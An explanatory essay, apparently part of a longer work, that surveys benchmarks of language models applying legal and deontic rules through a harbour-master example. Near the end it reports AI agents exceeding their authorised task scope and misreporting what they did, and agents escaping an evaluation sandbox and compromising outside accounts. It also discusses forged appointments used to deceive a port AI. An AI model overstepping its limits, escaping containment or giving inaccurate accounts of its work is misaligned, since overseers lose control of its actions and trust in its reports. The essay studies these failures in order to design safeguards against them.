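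Newer models do better on problems of this size. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic psychological test. The model sees a rule, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and four cards with a fact on each side. It must choose the cards that could reveal a violation, here "blood" and "no gloves". Half of the 160 problems had rules about duties, and half had arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine models did better on duties, as people do. Without examples, the best, gpt-oss-120b, solved every problem about duties and 70% of the others.

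Weaker models tended to overlook the word "not". The smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card that showed a violation 93% of the time when the card showed that something forbidden had happened, but 48% of the time when it showed that something required had not happened. A port's AI with the same weakness would notice a ship that entered against orders more readily than one that failed to leave when ordered to.

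The best models therefore no longer have difficulty finding a breach of a short, explicit rule. But none of these problems includes an act that, like Alba's closure, breaks a duty and still takes effect.

### Turning legal text into rules

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, gave eight models a harder task. The models had to translate 22 passages about complaints, taken from an Australian consumer code for telephone companies, into rules in a defeasible logic with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. Experts had already written 52 rules for the same passages. The best result came from a version of GPT-4o that had received extra training on 44 other passages. It wrote 45 rules, which included full matches for 36 of the experts' 52 rules.

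The comparison is somewhat harsh. If a model splits one expert rule into two that together mean the same, at most one can match. Some of the unmatched rules also had good support in the text. But the models also made real errors. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One model included these permissions but left out the general prohibition they are exceptions to. Models also wrote conditions such as "has complied with clause (c)", but nothing in their translation of clause (c) used that condition. In a port's rulebook, the same mistake could mean that the exception for a leaking tanker never applies.

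The models correctly labelled every rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. This offers an office only limited reassurance, because the logic in the experiment has no symbol for legal power. A model translating "the harbour master may close the port for up to 72 hours" would most naturally write a permission, as Lindahl did, and the label would count as correct.

Human experts also disagree about how to translate rules into formal logic. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules when they worked independently, and between 26% and 53% after they settled on a common vocabulary. A formal version of a port's rules is therefore only one possible interpretation, and someone with the authority to interpret the rules, such as the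 board, should approve it before the AI uses it.

### Three ways to divide the work

Applying a rule to a case involves interpreting the rule, classifying the facts and drawing the conclusion. Designers can give all three steps to a language model, or divide them among the model, people and a solver (a program that draws conclusions from formal rules).

| Design | Who interprets the rules? | Who classifies the case? | Who draws the conclusion? |
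| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reasons in prose | The model, afresh each time | The model | The model |
| The model translates and a solver decides | The model, in code that people can read | The model | The solver |
| People write the rules and the model classifies the facts | People, in advance | The model | The solver |

The third design is a variation on an old one. In 1986 Sergot and several colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. Lawyers' "expert systems" of that period also applied written rules to facts that a person entered.

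Much of the evidence on these designs comes from SARA, a 2020 dataset of 376 invented tax cases. Its makers edited nine sections of the US tax code to remove ambiguities and translated every section and case into Prolog by hand. With both translations, a solver answers all the cases correctly, so any errors in the second and third designs come from the model's translation.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared the first two designs on the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If the model's program didn't run, the system gave no answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

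| Model | Prose: right / wrong | Translation: right / wrong / no answer | Share of given answers that were wrong: prose, translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 24%, 20% |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 44%, 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 26%, 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 52%, 44% |

Translation made the answers more reliable for all four models, but only o3 also got more cases right. GPT-5 got more cases right with a method that needs no solver. Jurayj and colleagues ran it twice in prose and accepted an answer only if both runs agreed. It got 73 cases right and 9 wrong, and gave no answer in 18. Much of the benefit of translation may therefore come from declining to answer doubtful cases, which a system can also do without a solver.

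Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost a taxpayer, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments and $270 for every case without an answer. Using o3 would cost about $6,400 per return in prose and about $47 with translation. The gap is so large because the estimate depends on the size of errors as well as their frequency. Two runs of GPT-5 in prose made fewer mistakes than translation but would still cost more, about $219 against $123, though the $219 figure is very uncertain. The size of a mistake matters for an office too, since reopening a port an hour late is much less serious than obeying an impostor for a week.

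In the third design, Jurayj and colleagues gave each model the human-written rules and five similar cases that people had already translated, and asked it to translate only the facts of the new case. Ordinary chat models did consistently better here than "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although the reasoning models did better in the other two designs. Perhaps extended reasoning helps a model work out a rule but distracts it when it only has to describe the facts in somebody else's terms.

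#### Where the errors enter

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) examines the second design in more detail. Its 6,232 tasks cover US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. For each task, the model receives the relevant rules and the facts, and either answers in prose or writes a Prolog program. Dou and colleagues compared eight general-purpose models on small sets of especially hard tasks.

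Neither writing programs nor answering in prose worked better on every task. On 78 hard questions about housing law, all eight models did better when they wrote programs, though none scored above 47 out of 100. On 30 hard yes-or-no questions about tax, seven of the eight did better in prose. Worked examples also had very uneven effects. They raised the share of hard baggage fees that o3's programs got right from 18.5% to 91%, but lowered its score on the hard tax calculations from 44% to 15%. The question sets are small and the margins of error are wide, so modest differences between models mean little.

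When GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed a case at every attempt, Dou and colleagues looked for the mistake in the program. The table gives the figures for programs written without worked examples.

| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | None |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | None | None | 6.5% |
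| Immigration appeals | 77% | None | None | 23% |

A solver doesn't miscalculate, so a wrong calculation here means the model gave the solver the wrong sum. In housing and immigration law, most errors were errors of interpretation, which the third design would remove or at least turn into human ones. In tax law, about half were errors of classification, such as recording the wrong marital status for filing, and these would remain. But the programs used as the standard of comparison also came from a language model. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it gave the right answer, which it could do for the wrong reason.

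These models had to produce a new translation each time, but a port would not need to have its rules translated again for every order. A model could draft the translation once, and the board could correct and approve it. The second design would then become the third, and people would have less to type.

#### Rules that change

A model that reasons in prose can also seem to apply a rule when it is partly relying on memory. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested for this by mixing cases from SARA with rewordings that kept the same meaning and asking models to pick out the original. A model that does so more often than chance has probably seen the benchmark in training. They also changed the figures in the tax rules, changed those in the cases by up to 30%, and calculated the new answers with the human-written Prolog.

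They conclude that memory had inflated the scores of models working in prose, which became unreliable when the figures changed. Systems that combined a model with human-written rules handled the changes better. This favours the third design for an office whose rules are old and well known. If a legislature shortens a president's deadline for vetoing a bill, a model that has read the old figure thousands of times may go on using it, whereas a solver uses the figure in the current rules.

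The comparison gives the third design an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The human-written rules also produced the answer key, so a mistake in them would count as correct. A port has no answer key, and if the programmer puts the 72-hour limit in the wrong clause, the solver will make the same mistake every time, though the board can at least find it and correct it in one place. With prose, the problem is inconsistency. Horner and colleagues found that their models could give different outputs for the same input even at settings meant to prevent this, so a model might treat Brun's order as valid in the morning and void in the afternoon.

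People can't settle all questions of interpretation in advance, either. If the rules make an exception for a leaking "tanker" and a fuel barge leaks, a model that classifies the barge as a tanker or not is also interpreting the rule. It should pass such cases to the harbour master or the board.

### No test of powers, immunities or roles

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell who has the power to change a rule, who is immune from the change, or whether a message from an officeholder is official. A search found no tests of language models on Hohfeld's categories, though some may exist under another name. In related work, *LexRel* (2025) sorts the legal relations in Chinese civil cases into 265 types, 200 of them relations of obligation. But a model can recognise a contract between two companies without knowing which of them has the power to end it.

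The gap matters because a model could score perfectly on the existing problems about duties and still reason wrongly about powers. For example, it might conclude that the port is open on Monday afternoon because Alba should have consulted the pilots before closing it.

The harbour case would make a suitable test. Each problem would give the model the port's rules, a register of appointments and a message, and the model would have to say whether the act took effect and whether the sender broke a duty. The examiners would then change one fact at a time. In one pair of problems, Alba would send "Reopen the port" on Monday evening and then on Tuesday evening. In another, the duty to consult would become a condition of validity, as it is in the neighbouring port. In a third, Brun would ask for a favour for his brother's yacht, then issue the same request as a priority order. A model that confused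 validity with permission would do well when the two answers agreed and badly when they differed, which an overall score would hide. Varying the names and time limits would make memorised answers less useful.

### When the facts are false

Suppose that Drago forges a board resolution appointing himself harbour master and sends it to the port's AI. The model classifies the text as a resolution that appoints Drago. Under the board's rules, whoever the board appoints is harbour master, so when Drago orders a closure, the solver derives that captains must stay out. No step contains an error of interpretation, classification or inference, but the AI is now serving an impostor because the premise that the board adopted the resolution is false.

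The pseudocode makes `board(sender)` a condition of an appointment, which helps only if `sender` is whoever sent the message. If the model fills in that field from the signature at the bottom of an email, anyone can pass as the board by typing its name. The text can show what a message orders and whom it claims to come from, but checking that claim requires evidence from outside the text, such as a cryptographic signature or an entry in the register. A separate program should therefore check this evidence and fill in the sender, and the model should be unable to change the result. As with Carmo's credentials, this establishes who sent the message but not in what capacity, so the model would still have to distinguish Brun's orders from his requests.

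Existing benchmarks don't measure resistance to this kind of deception, because they present the facts as true. When a model in DeonticBench recorded the wrong facts, it had misread an accurate description. A model could get a perfect score by never misreading anything and still accept forgeries as real.

Some false facts also do more damage than others. A false entry in the pilots' log hides one breach of duty, and the port is closed either way, but a false appointment makes every later order from the same person look valid. It makes sense for the AI to accept a routine log entry but to check an appointment with the board through a second channel. A solver can help if it lists the facts its conclusion depends on, so that somebody can check them. If it gives only the conclusion and a formal proof, it may make people more confident in a forgery.

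### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

An AI that serves an office should accept only orders that the office has the power to give, and it should carry them out only in ways that its own authority allows. The port's AI, for example, may assign slots to ships, but it may not close or reopen the port on its own initiative. A model could describe both limits accurately when asked and still exceed them while carrying out a task.

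OpenAI met a problem of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

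Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The port would face the same trade-off. If Brun tells the AI to clear the queue of ships by six o'clock and the port is closed, a model that gives up easily will report that it can't be done, while a very persistent one may look for a way to open the port.

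Both articles rely on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and neither gives scores or describes the tests, so they don't show whether the model misunderstood its limits or understood and exceeded them. Clearer rules would help with the first problem but do little for the second. An experiment could separate the two by asking a model whether it may take a certain step, then giving it a task, with working controls, in which that step would be useful. Inaccurate reports from the AI make both problems worse, because the port board relies on the AI's log to find out what happened.

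One precaution is to remove the model's ability to act without a power, rather than rely on its restraint. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* defines an "illegitimate ability" as something an agent can currently do without holding a power that covers it. In its example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. The broker goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell them, but he still can because they are in his shop. Alba has an illegitimate ability if the port's gate still responds to her password after her dismissal. The AI has one if it controls the gate directly and can open it without an order from the harbour master. Designers can remove both abilities by giving sole control of the gate to a separate program that opens it only when the record contains a valid order.

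The framework checks every situation that the agents' actions could produce for illegitimate abilities, so it can catch a series of individually harmless steps that together get an agent past a barrier. The paper cites a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the platform's systems. But the analysis covers only the actions that designers include in their description of the system. Digital Trends also describes a later case in which an agent got out through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. If the designers of a port's gate don't know about such a gap, their analysis will wrongly show that the AI can't open the gate without an order.
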